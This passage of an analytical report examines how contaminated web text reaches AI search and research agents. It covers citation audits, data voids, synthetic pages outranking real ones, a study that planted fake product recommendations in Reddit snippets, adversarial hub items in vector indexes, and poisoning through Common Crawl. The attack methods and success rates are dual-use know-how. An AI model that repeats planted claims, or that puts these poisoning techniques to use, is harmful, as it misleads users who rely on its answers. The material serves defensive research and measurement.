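| Žatuchin | Citations about 66 brands | Top 10: 11% | – |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | Citations for 712 questions | Top 25: 16% to 32%, by engine | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Schulte and colleagues | Daily citations for 32 questions | – | 0.63 to 0.83 |
| Yang | News citations only | Top 20: 29% to 67%, by provider | 0.69 to 0.83 |

The Gini figures are a poor guide to how many agents the top sites reach, because the coefficient also depends on the number of rarely cited sites. If an engine cites ten sites ten times each, the Gini is 0 and those ten sites hold all the citations. If it also cites 90 other sites once each, the Gini rises to 0.43, but the share of the original ten falls to 53%. In Yang's data, Perplexity had a higher Gini than Google for news, 0.77 against 0.69, although its top 20 sites had a smaller share. Perplexity cited 1,430 different news sites, while Google's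 models cited 881.

Schulte and colleagues asked the same few questions every day, which gave the same sites many chances to reappear and may also have raised their figures. So the difference between their average of 0.715 and a lower number from another audit doesn't show that AI search became more concentrated.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues compared six AI engines with Google and Bing on the same questions to test whether AI answers are more concentrated than ordinary search. All six had a lower Gini than either search engine, meaning they were less concentrated. The difference was statistically clear against both search engines for Gemini and Grok, and against Google alone for ChatGPT. However, the AI engines cited only 4.3 pages per answer on average, compared with 10.3 for the search engines, and 82% of Grok's answers cited nothing. The researchers suspect that these low counts explain part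 of the difference.

### The 68% claim and the changes of September 2025

An index from the public-relations industry attributes 68% of AI citations to 15 domains. No audit covering all kinds of citations found nearly as much concentration. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, the top 15 sites received 19% of citations.

The gap probably arises because the percentages are shares of different totals. The same 15 sites received 19% of all citations but 81% of those that went to the top 25, because the second figure leaves out thousands of smaller sites. A ranking that combines the leading sites of several platforms can produce a large percentage in the same way. The 68% would be comparable with an audit only if it were a share of all citations from a known set of questions. It is also unrelated to two similar figures from the academic studies, the 67.3% for OpenAI's top 20 news sites and the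 68% overlap between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results.

Marketing firms also reported that ChatGPT suddenly changed its sources in September 2025. According to Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, ChatGPT cited Reddit in about 60% of answers in early August but only about 10% by mid-September, and its citations of Wikipedia also fell steeply. One suggested cause was that Google had just removed a setting that let software request 100 search results at once.

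None of the academic audits can confirm the drop, because none includes ChatGPT's answers to the same questions from before and after it. Yang's data end in May 2025, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues collected their queries in July and August. If Semrush's numbers are right, random variation probably doesn't explain the drop, because it changes which sites appear in a single answer but averages out over many questions. The remaining possibilities are that ChatGPT or its backend changed, or that Semrush changed how it collected its data.

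The 60% is also a share of answers. If each answer has 15 citations, a site cited once in 60% of answers has only 4% of all citations, so the claimed starting point is less remarkable than it sounds. A fall from 60% to 10% of answers would then be a fall from 4% to 0.7% of citations. But the share of answers is more useful for estimating exposure, and a sixfold drop in it would mean that the reach of a contaminated Reddit thread could change within weeks without any change to Reddit.

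### From a domain's citations to one page's readers

A citation is only indirect evidence that an agent read a page. Žatuchin notes that a system can retrieve pages it doesn't cite, write an answer from what the model learned in training, or attach links after it has determined the answer. Contaminated text on an uncited page can still affect the agent, and a cited page may have contributed only a short snippet.

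The audits also give every question the same weight. If a page appears in one answer out of 712, the question behind that answer might be one that a single person asks each year or one that a million people ask each day. Only the companies that run the engines know how often people ask each question, so outside researchers can't convert citation shares into numbers of reads.

As with visits, a domain's share of citations is usually far larger than a single page's. Wikipedia received 5,800 citations in Žatuchin's audit, or 4.4% of the total. If these had been divided equally among one article per brand in each language, for 66 brands and 12 languages, each article would have received about seven. Someone who altered one article would then have reached 0.006% of all citations. The true division is surely less even, but an article about one phone company is unlikely to be cited in answers about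 another.

Allaham and Diakopoulos give enough numbers to see the difference across a whole audit. Their roughly 32,700 citations went to 26,266 different web addresses, so the average address received only 1.25 citations from four engines and 712 questions. The engines also had few addresses in common. If one adds up the number of different addresses that each engine cited, the total is 27,264, which is just 998 more than the number for all four together. At most 998 addresses, or 3.8%, can therefore have appeared in the answers of more than one engine. (The true overlap may be higher, because some engines add tracking codes to their links, and the same page then has two addresses.)

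This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the risk, in which nearly all agents read the same few pages. Agents return to the same sites, but they mostly read different pages there when their questions differ. Many agents will read the same page if they ask similar questions, or if the page comes up repeatedly for different questions.

Even agents that ask an identical question don't all read the same pages. Schulte and colleagues sent each question to each engine up to ten times in quick succession and compared the runs that cited at least one source. The average overlap between the sources cited in two runs ranged from 32% to 43%, depending on the subject. For two lists of equal length, an overlap of 35% means that they share about half their entries. The overlap from one day to the next was almost the same, at 34% to 42%, so most of the variation comes from chance rather than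 changes to the web.

So a contaminated page may reach only half the agents that ask the relevant question on a given day. But this protects an agent that asks once much more than one that asks repeatedly. If the page has an independent 50% chance of appearing in each search, an agent that searches daily has a 99.9% chance of encountering it within ten days.

### Questions that few pages answer

For most questions, a contaminated page competes with many others for a place in the answer, but on some subjects hardly any other pages exist. Researchers call such a gap a *data void*, and an obscure page can dominate the answers to questions about those subjects.

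Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this. They asked AI systems to choose between two products, using 108 pairs of famous brands, such as Nike and Adidas, and 108 pairs of specialized ones, such as the coffee makers Aeropress and Chemex. The systems drew on a smaller set of sites for the specialized products. The proportion of unique domains was 68.6%, compared with 74.2% for the famous brands, and the overlap between AI systems was 1.1 percentage points higher. These differences are small, but Aeropress is still a fairly well-known brand, so real data voids should show a stronger effect.

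Models may also be easier to mislead about subjects they have little information on. In another test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products or firms based on search snippets. When they swapped two names throughout the snippets, items moved by an average of 2.6 places in rankings of well-known products and 4.6 places in rankings of little-known ones. Just shuffling the snippets moved them almost as much, by 2.3 and 4.2 places. Because the rankings of little-known items were already unstable, the experiment can't show how much of their extra movement came from the model relying on the altered text.

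Data voids are central to a dispute about the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the network in 33% of their responses. Some observers concluded that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to absorb.

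Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They put their own questions to four chatbots and found disinformation in only 5% of the responses. About 8% of the responses referred to Pravda network sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. These references were concentrated in questions about narrow claims that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers concluded that the chatbots cited the network because they lacked better sources, and that this could explain the results without anyone having manipulated the models.

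The two percentages don't contradict each other, because the studies asked different questions. NewsGuard started from false claims that the network was known to have spread, so its questions tended to concern subjects on which the network had published a lot. Its result estimates what happens when somebody asks about one of those claims. Estimating how often ordinary users receive Russian propaganda would also require knowing how often they ask such questions. Neither study establishes whether the network intends to influence AI models. For addressing exposure, the data-void explanation is more useful than the grooming one, because it predicts which questions are at risk and suggests that publishing reliable pages about them would help.

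A page in a data void reaches a large share of a small audience. If agents ask an obscure question 20 times a day and a contaminated page appears in 90% of the runs, it gets 18 exposures a day. If agents ask a popular question 20,000 times a day and a contaminated page appears in only 2% of the runs, it gets 400. An attacker would have to fill about 22 such voids to match the popular page. That may be easier than getting one page into the results for a heavily contested query, especially for a network that publishes automatically.

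A data void can also gain a large audience suddenly. After an unexpected event, many people may search for a name that almost no page mentioned the day before. Agents that look up the name are most exposed in the first few hours, when many people are asking about it and few sources cover it.

### When synthetic pages fill the search results

Cheap text generation could make it easier to fill data voids and to add pages on crowded subjects. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran an AI-text detector on the cited pages they could download and classified about 16% as AI-generated. The proportion was highest for Copilot (27.8%) and lowest for ChatGPT (7.3%). The true figures may be higher, since in a test the detector missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text.

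An AI-generated page is contaminated only if it misleads or redirects an agent, and many are accurate. But if ranking systems place AI-generated pages above others, the share of text from a few generators can grow faster in the results than on the web.

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how ranking programs choose between real and AI-generated pages, using 1,000 questions from a standard search dataset. For each question, they started with ten real web pages from Google's results and added AI-generated articles one at a time, until 20 of the 30 pages were synthetic. To imitate content farms, they had a model combine the real pages into new articles written to rank well. At each stage, two ranking programs each chose their top ten pages. One, BM25, scores pages by how well their words match the query, and the other used a small language model.

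| Synthetic share of the pool | Share of the top ten with BM25 | Share of the top ten with the language model |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 43% | 45% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% |

If the rankers had treated all pages alike, the top ten would have had the same mix of synthetic and real pages as the pool. Instead, in the last stage with BM25, each synthetic article was about twice as likely as each real page to reach the top ten. Yet the accuracy of the answers hardly changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% with BM25 and from 68.4% to 70.2% with the language model. This isn't surprising, because the synthetic articles were based on the real pages and contained the correct answer more often (67% of the time, compared with 52%).

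A company that monitored only accuracy would therefore not notice that most of its sources had changed. No harm has occurred yet, but the answers now depend on whoever operates the generators. If one operator began inserting the same false claim into all its articles, the ten results would no longer be independent, and an agent that compared them would find that they agreed.

Yu and colleagues also tested misleading articles, made by having a model replace names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. These did much worse in the rankings. They made up 67% of the pool, but only 19% of the top ten when BM25 ranked the articles and less than 0.1% when the language model did. Even with BM25, only 0.5% of the sources the answering model cited were misleading articles, although its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%.

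The contrast between the two versions comes partly from how the researchers wrote the articles. They based the first set on pages that already ranked well and wrote the misleading set without access to those pages. An attacker could copy a successful page and change a single fact, and the experiment doesn't show that either ranker would detect the change. The experiment also used only 30 pages per question and lacked a real search engine's spam filters and link-based scores, which might keep new content farms out of the top ten.

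## Pages that are retrieved for many different questions

AI systems cite Reddit often, but the citations are spread across a huge number of threads, so the site's popularity is a poor guide to how widely any one thread is read. A contaminated thread's reach depends on how often agents retrieve it when people ask about its subject.

### Measuring recurrence

Zhang and colleagues measure this with *recurrence*, the share of a set of questions for which an agent retrieves the same page. For a page u and a set of questions Q, it is:

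**ρ(u) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]**

|Q| is the number of questions, and R(q) is the set of pages the agent retrieves for question q. The sum runs over all the questions and adds 1 whenever u is in that set. For example, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video's recurrence was 1. Google's Gemini Deep Research cited a video about cancelling Xfinity, an American internet service, in answers to 19 of 33 questions, or 58%.

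A page's recurrence times the number of questions agents receive about its topic gives an estimate of how often they read it. If agents received 1,000 questions a day about cancelling Xfinity, they would read a page with a recurrence of 58% about 580 times a day, whether its site was famous or obscure. The formula gives every question the same weight, so the estimate is wrong if people use some wordings much more often than others.

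Recurrence also depends on which questions are in the set. If we added 99 questions on other subjects to the 11 about vacuum cleaners, the video's recurrence would fall from 1 to 0.1, even though it would have just as many readers. A recurrence figure therefore means little unless we know the questions.

### The same threads for differently worded questions

Zhang and colleagues started with 230 questions on 199 topics. They chose topics that people often look up on forums and where manipulation could do harm or make money. A language model reworded each question ten times, and the researchers then randomly selected 11 topics with 176 questions. The topics included brunch in Detroit, antivirus software, cryptocurrency and dating apps for divorced men over 50. The three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, received Google results through the same service and used GPT-4o-mini, a small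 OpenAI model from 2024, to write their reports.

The researchers counted pages from eight platforms as user-generated content: Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. They called a page recurring if a system retrieved it for at least two questions in the same topic.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-generated share of retrieved addresses | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
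| Recurring user-generated pages | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Topics with at least one such page | 10 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 11 |
| Most questions that retrieved a single page | 13 | 16 | 11 |

Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of each system's user-generated addresses. A page counted as recurring if it was retrieved for at least two questions, which is a low threshold because two is only 6% of the questions in a topic with 33. A few pages were far above this threshold, as the last row shows.

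The number of recurring pages varied greatly by topic. For STORM, 24 pages recurred across the 11 questions about dating apps, but only six across the 11 about antivirus software. Questions about weight-loss supplements produced one recurring page for STORM and none for the other two systems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that health authorities and similar sources dominate the results on that topic.

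Different systems often returned to the same pages. The Jaccard index (shared pages divided by distinct pages in either set) for two systems' sets of recurring pages ranged from 0.125 to 0.204. These values are low partly because the sets differ in size. Co-STORM had 54 recurring pages and STORM had 163, so their index could not have exceeded 0.33 even if STORM's set had included all of Co-STORM's. STORM's set included 37 of the 54 pages (69%). One altered thread could therefore reach users of several systems that share a search backend.

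This is compatible with the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, in which the average address received only 1.25 citations, because they asked 712 separate questions, whereas the questions within each topic here are mostly rewordings of one another. Agents rarely read the same page for unrelated questions, but they do so much more often when only the wording differs.

The researchers could see only the pages that commercial systems cited, not all the pages those systems retrieved. Of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, 623 (12.1%) were to user-generated pages, and 102 of these pages recurred, with at least one in every topic. Three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations (0.4%) were to such pages. OpenAI's agent may avoid forums when it searches or discard them later, either of which would partly protect its users from contaminated threads. It may also read forums without citing them, which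 would not protect users.

These percentages don't apply to the web as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose topics where forums are prominent. Questions about tax law or chemistry would probably lead to fewer pages that anyone can edit.

### From exposure to citation to mention

To measure the effect of a contaminated page, Zhang and colleagues placed software between each open system and the search service. For each system and topic, they chose the user-generated page that the system had previously retrieved most often. The software added to that page's snippet a sentence recommending an invented product or business, but only when a search returned the page. The results therefore do not describe a typical page.

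They recorded three events in each run: whether the agent received the altered snippet, whether its report cited the page, and whether the report mentioned the invented name. A report can cite the page for its genuine content without mentioning the name.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Exposed runs that cited the page | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
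| Exposed runs that mentioned the name | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| All runs that mentioned the name | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The 38% to 51% range in the study's abstract comes from the third row, so it applies only to runs where the agent received the altered text. Of all reports, 22% to 37% mentioned the name.

Even the last row is probably too high as an average over all 11 topics. STORM's rates match 109 exposed runs out of 143, the number of questions left after removing the 33 about supplements, on which STORM had no exposures. Including those 33 would lower its exposure rate to about 62% and the share of all its reports that mentioned the name to about 30%.

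Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure was the bottleneck. The clearest evidence is from Co-STORM, which cited the altered page in every exposed run and no others, so its citation rate equaled its exposure rate. Exposure also limited mentions, since the name never appeared in unexposed runs. On the supplement topics, there was almost nothing to return.

The later steps also mattered. STORM received the text in 76% of runs but mentioned the name in fewer than half of those, so most of its runs that omitted the name had received the text. For the other two systems, most of the runs that omitted the name had not received it. When the researchers altered every retrieved page from one community, OmniThink's exposure rose from 57% to 86%, but the share of all its runs that mentioned the name fell from 21.7% to 20.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute OmniThink's greater resistance to its selection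 of only the best-matching pieces of text.

The invented names also appeared more often on some topics than on others. A fictitious roadside-assistance company appeared in 67% of exposed reports by Co-STORM and 100% of those by STORM, but a fictitious cryptocurrency appeared in only 30% and 0%. The model may handle unknown investments more cautiously, as the researchers suggest. Most topics had only 11 questions, though, so a single run could change a topic's rate by nine percentage points or more.

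A snippet is short, so the added sentence made up a large part of it. In another test, the agents received full Reddit threads, and the added passage was at most 3.9% of everything the search returned. The name still appeared in 52.5% of Co-STORM's exposed reports, 40.6% of STORM's and 29.7% of OmniThink's. Surrounding the false claim with much more genuine text lowered the rate only modestly, and only for two of the systems.

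A follow-up on supplements found a very different exposure rate from the original supplement topics. The researchers collected 460 questions from Reddit posts about substances with little reliable evidence, such as experimental peptides (short chains of amino acids), and tested whether Co-STORM would mention a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM received the altered text in 99 runs (21.5%), cited it in 97 and mentioned the compound in 46 (10% of all runs). General questions about weight loss lead to established health sites, but few of those sites discuss obscure peptides, so questions about them resemble data voids. Reddit threads were also especially likely to match the questions because the questions came from Reddit.

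The study simulated the attack and did not measure whether a real attacker's text would survive moderation, enter the search index and leave the page's ranking intact. Zhang and colleagues also did not check whether the same pages keep recurring over time. They did not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's agents, because that would have required publishing false text on the live web. The rates therefore apply only to three research systems that used a small model, and only once a popular page has been contaminated and indexed.

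### Defences and their costs

Ignoring all user-generated pages would stop this kind of contamination. When the researchers blocked the eight platforms for Co-STORM, it retrieved 10.2 addresses per question instead of 12.5 and did not search for replacements. A language model graded the resulting reports 4.26 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.30 before. The researchers describe blocking as a loss of quality, but the measured loss is tiny. They argue that such grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the value of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since a well-written report on brunch in Detroit could still lack the opinions of anyone who has eaten there, but the experiment doesn't establish how much users would lose. Blocking the eight platforms also doesn't cover smaller forums and hacked websites.

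Another option is to have a language model check each retrieved text for manipulation. This would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls, or 7% to 11% if only user-generated pages were checked. The study doesn't report a detection rate, so it's unclear how much manipulation these checks would catch.

Simpler filters that flag awkward text don't help, because the planted passages read more smoothly than genuine posts. The researchers also compared each manipulated report with the same system's clean report on the same question. The two were more alike than clean reports on different questions within a topic, so a check for unusual reports would not detect the manipulation. This similarity is unsurprising, because only a sentence or two had changed. A real defender also wouldn't have the clean report for comparison.

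Requiring corroboration looks more promising. In *Voluntary Servitude* (2026), Zendel, Levy and colleagues studied agents that choose between businesses after reading reviews, some of them fake. When they instructed the agent to require independent support before rejecting a business on safety grounds, the share of questions on which it chose the attacker's business fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. The attacker in this test did not adapt to the rule, but one who expected it could plant the same claim on several sites. How well the rule works therefore depends on how well the agent can tell whether its sources are independent.

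Forum moderators are also responding. In *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, 404 Media reported that r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and longevity, had banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Its moderators blamed spam from companies that they said were using the community to influence AI answers. Zhang and colleagues mention moderation changes that followed publicity about their study. But the study may not have prompted this ban, because the moderators gave a different reason and 404 Media reported the ban about a week before it covered the study.

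Like blocking Reddit, the ban removes honest discussion along with the advertising. Finer moderation is difficult because, as Tingwei Zhang pointed out in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, real people recommend restaurants too, and a moderator can't forbid such comments just because one might mislead a language model. His co-author Hal Triedman added that AI developers rely on the judgment of volunteer moderators and editors who are already under strain. Reddit replied that it has 20 years of experience removing inauthentic content and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them.

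### Why some items are near everything in a vector index

The pages in the Cornell experiments came from a search engine. Many retrieval-augmented systems instead use a vector index, which returns the k passages whose vectors are nearest to the question's. A vector index doesn't use links or visits to choose passages, but it still returns some far more often than others.

*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) gives the standard measure, the *k-occurrence* of an item x. It is written N_k(x) and counts the points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. In a search system the points are queries, so N_k(x) divided by the number of queries is the item's recurrence. Items with a very high count are *hubs*, and the presence of hubs is called *hubness*. *GICDM* (2026) uses the term *antihubs* for items that are never among the nearest neighbours of any other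 item.

*HypRAG* (2026) shows how severe the imbalance can be. It ran 6,980 queries on 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, and kept the ten nearest passages for each query. With one method of turning passages into vectors, 97.45% of the passages never appeared in the results, and the remaining 2,550 or so appeared an average of 27 times each. Some passages had to be left out because there were only 69,800 places to fill, but random selection would have left out only about half. *HypRAG* calls this result catastrophic and proposes a better method, so the figures illustrate a severe failure rather than typical behavior.

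Hubs arise because of how distances behave when vectors have hundreds of dimensions. The squared distance between a query q and an item x is:

**‖q − x‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖x‖² − 2q·x**

The first term is the same for every item, so it doesn't affect their order. If the queries are spread evenly around the centre of the data, the last term averages to zero over all queries. That leaves ‖x‖², the item's squared distance from the centre. Items near the centre are therefore closer to the queries on average, regardless of their subject.

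In two or three dimensions this head start matters little, because most queries have some item right beside them. With many dimensions, hardly any item is close to a given query. If every coordinate of q and x is drawn independently from the same bell curve, the squared distance between them has a standard deviation equal to √(2/D) times its average, where D is the number of dimensions. For D = 2 the standard deviation is as large as the average, but for D = 1,000 it is only 4.5% of the average. Nearly all items are then about equally far from the query, so a small head start can put the same central items into the results for many queries. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) calls this bias *spatial centrality* and notes that it grows with the number of dimensions.

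*Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) shows this growth on artificial data by measuring the skewness of the k-occurrences, which is zero if they are symmetric around their average and large if a few items have very high counts. Skewness rose from −0.10 to 2.32 and then to 11.62 as the number of dimensions increased. Scaling all the vectors to the same length reduced the last figure to 0.37, because no item was then nearer to the centre than any other.

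Scaling helps less if the vectors all point in roughly similar directions, because the centre of the data is then away from the origin and some items are closer to that centre than others. Although hubs cause problems, *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) found that they speed up a common type of search software, which moves through an index from neighbour to neighbour.

### Hubs that an attacker creates

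*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested whether someone could create a hub on purpose. It shares two authors with the deep-research study. The test used a system that finds images to match a written caption, with 5,000 images and 25,000 captions. The strongest natural hub ranked first for 102 captions, about 20 times the average of five per image. When the researchers slightly altered an image to make it a hub, it ranked first for an average of 21,136 captions, or about 84%, even though most of them were unrelated to the image.

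The image is popular only because of its position among the vectors. A web page usually has to attract links or visitors before search engines show it to many people, which takes time and draws attention. A new item in a vector index can immediately become the top result for thousands of queries, even if no person has ever looked at it. Such an item lacks the protection that popular web pages may get from their many watchful readers. An attacker does need a way to add items to the collection, which is easy on a shopping site with outside sellers and much harder in a company's internal archive.

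The planted hub image mostly pushed correct images out of first place without removing them from the results. The share of correct images ranked first fell from 48.4% to 10.9%, while the share in the top ten fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%. An agent that used only the first result would usually get the planted image, while one that looked at all ten would still get the correct image about as often as before, but nearly always together with the planted one.

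The 84% figure is close to the worst case. When users searched with an image instead of a caption, the planted image ranked first for only 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the model. The researchers also tested a demonstration system from Pinecone, a company that sells vector databases, without knowing exactly which model it used. Their image ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%. The attack on caption search depended on knowing roughly how the target model worked. Images made with other models ranked first for about 76% of captions when one of those models was closely related to the target, and for less than 1% when none was.

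Caption queries are easier to exploit than image queries because models place text and images in separate regions of the vector space. In one model, the average similarity between an image and its correct caption was only 0.311, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A planted image could therefore outrank the correct image without being very similar to the caption. Two random images had an average similarity of 0.292, compared with 0.014 for a random image and a random text, so a planted image has to be much more similar to an image query to outrank other images.

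A text-only index has the same advantage, because its questions and passages are both text. Zhang, Suya and colleagues note that attacks on text collections often need many planted documents, whereas a single planted image can attract many captions. Changes to text are also harder to hide. An attacker can change an image's colours by amounts too small to see, but has to change text by at least a whole character, and pushing a passage towards a particular vector tends to produce odd wording that readers or filters can spot. Most browsing agents read text, so the 84% figure shouldn't be applied to them.

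Fluent text written for one topic can still influence an agent that searches a text index, though how well it works depends on the search method. Zendel and colleagues tested collections in which about a fifth of the pages contained fabricated reviews. The agent chose the attacker's business for 30% to 57% of questions when the system matched keywords, and for 1% to 31% when it compared vectors. Keyword search returned a contaminated page for most questions, while vector search did so only when it could return five pages. Here too, much of the difference came from how often the agent received a contaminated page.

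### Finding and suppressing hubs

The owner of an index can look for hubs by running many queries and counting how often each item appears. One defence, *querybank normalization*, keeps a set of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that matches too many of them. In tests by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, it reduced how often the planted image ranked first from 85% of captions to zero, though the image still reached the top ten for 12%. A faster version left it in the top ten for 45%. The full version takes a lot of computation for a large collection, because the owner must repeat it whenever new items arrive.

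The defence did little against hubs aimed at a single subject. The researchers divided the captions into 1,000 groups with similar meanings and made images for particular groups. These images ranked first for all the captions in their group without the defence and for 95.3% of them with it. Such an image matches few of the typical queries in the stock, so its score looks normal.

*Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that flags suspicious items for a person to review. The scanner finds the 20 items nearest to each of 10,000 sample queries, counts how often each item appears, and compares that count with the median for the whole collection. It also checks whether the queries that retrieve an item cover many unrelated subjects, which is typical of a hub designed to match everything. Several of the researchers work for Cisco, which publishes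 the scanner as free software.

They tested it on collections of about 5,000 items:

| Collection | Planted hubs | Items reviewed | Hubs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food images | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Food images | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Everyday images | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Everyday images | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Financial text | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

These results are good partly because the number of items reviewed was close to the number of hubs, but an owner wouldn't know how many hubs there are in advance. Reviewing 0.1% of a million-item index means looking at 1,000 items. If the index contained ten hubs, at least 990 of those items would be false alarms.

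A fixed threshold might avoid most of that work. Habler and colleagues scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no planted hubs, and every passage scored below 10. Their planted hubs scored between 13 and 17. But those hubs were in the small collections, so this comparison assumes that scores are comparable with those from an index about 200 times as large.

The scanner can also miss hubs for a single subject. The researchers made a collection with ten such hubs and 15 harmless items that matched queries on every subject. A scan of the whole collection, limited to ten alerts, found none of the hubs because harmless items took up all ten alerts. When the scanner used only queries on the targeted subject, it found every hub. An owner would therefore have to repeat the scan for every subject an attacker might target. Detection also gets harder when many items are planted, because they change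 what looks normal. The chance that a planted item scored above a clean one was essentially 100% when planted items made up at most 2% of a collection, but averaged 82% when they made up 30%.

For financial text, Habler and colleagues placed artificial vectors directly in the index instead of writing passages that would produce them. The test therefore shows that the scanner can find a text hub if one exists, but not that anyone could easily write one. The researchers also didn't test attackers who knew about the scanner and tried to avoid it.

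Counting how often an item appears doesn't show whether its content is true. A passage with a company's opening hours may come up constantly because many customers ask about them. If someone changed the hours in that passage, its vector and count would probably stay almost the same, so the scanner would have no basis for flagging it.

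## Shared crawls and datasets that many models and agents use

A web page can affect an agent that never opens it, because a crawler may have copied the page into a dataset. A developer may then have trained the agent's model on that dataset or loaded it into a collection that the agent searches. Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, is the largest free source of such copies. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, usually with more than two billion pages, and its archive holds more than 10 petabytes.

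### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl knows of far more pages than it fetches. For Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, its director and main engineer explained how it chooses. In August 2023 its database listed 25 billion addresses, while a monthly crawl stopped at about three billion. Since 2017 the choice has depended mainly on *harmonic centrality*, which for a domain v is:

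**H(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)**

The sum runs over every other domain u, and d(u, v) is the number of links in the shortest path from u to v. A domain that links directly to v adds 1, a domain two links away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to v adds nothing. If three domains link to v directly and ten more reach it in two steps, v scores 3 + 5 = 8.

Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank because spammers find it harder to manipulate. Suppose a spammer registers 1,000 domains that link only to one target. With the usual PageRank constant of 0.85, they give the target about 127 times the average domain's score, but they directly add only 1,000 points to its harmonic centrality. In Funel's 2017 graph, a single link from the most-linked domain could have added about 6.5 million points, because the 12.9 million domains that linked to it would then have been two steps from the target.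 The formula therefore offers little protection against someone who can place text on a domain that is already well connected.

Common Crawl calculates one score per domain and applies it to all the domain's pages. Sebastian Nagel told Allison (2024, *URL seeds?*) on the project's mailing list that the crawl samples pages from each registered domain, with the sample size set by the domain's rank. A little-read forum thread on a famous domain may therefore be more likely to be included than a widely read page on an obscure one. The crawler also prioritises new addresses and those it has not fetched for a while, though about half the addresses in a monthly crawl have appeared in earlier ones.

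Common Crawl says that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its crawl because its crawler avoids overloading servers and obeys robots.txt, a file sites use to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. Facebook and the *New York Times* block the crawler from most or all of their pages.

### From one crawl to many models

Common Crawl doesn't remove hate speech or other unwanted content, since some researchers want to study it. Model developers therefore train on filtered versions, and Baack found that they often reuse the same few. The filters typically keep one language, drop pages with listed words, remove duplicates and score the rest with a classifier trained on text that the developers consider good. Pile-CC's developers used web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times as their standard of good text.

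Common Crawl lists these filtered versions and models:

| Filtered version | Creator | Year | Model trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Google | 2019 | T5 |
| OSCAR | Inria and Sorbonne | 2019 | BLOOM |
| CCNet | Meta | 2019 | LLaMA |
| Pile-CC | EleutherAI | 2020 | Pythia |
| RefinedWeb | Technology Innovation Institute | 2023 | Falcon |

More than 80% of the training tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 came from Common Crawl. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report cited by Common Crawl, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

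That count is now several years old and may not describe the newest commercial models. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and leading companies increasingly keep their training data secret. Open datasets still depend almost completely on Common Crawl. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the dataset used for the open OLMo models, and all documents in two other large datasets, DCLM and FineWeb.

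When earlier models have used a dataset, developers of new models also have more reason to use it. The BigScience workshop, which built the BLOOM model in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered version of Common Crawl partly because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models.

Common Crawl holds only some of Wikipedia's articles, so developers usually add a *dump*, a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early Google language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later dataset, and 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Models for other languages often rely on Wikipedia more. Google trained multilingual BERT entirely on the 104 largest language editions.

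Because many models are trained on the same crawls and datasets, two models from different companies may learn the same false claim from one page and repeat it. Someone who asks both and gets the same answer has then consulted only one source.

### Text learned in training and text read with a question

If a company's support agent retrieves a contaminated passage from a stored Wikipedia dump, this is an exposure like any other. The company can look up which passage the agent read and delete it, so that later runs are safe from it.

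Training works differently because the text changes the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, and need not appear in the input when someone later asks a question. No exposure occurs at that point, so the four-factor product for affected runs doesn't apply. Every run of the model uses the altered weights, even if it never searches the web. Deleting the page from the dataset afterwards doesn't change a finished model, and Graf and colleagues note that fixing the problem may require training a new model from scratch.

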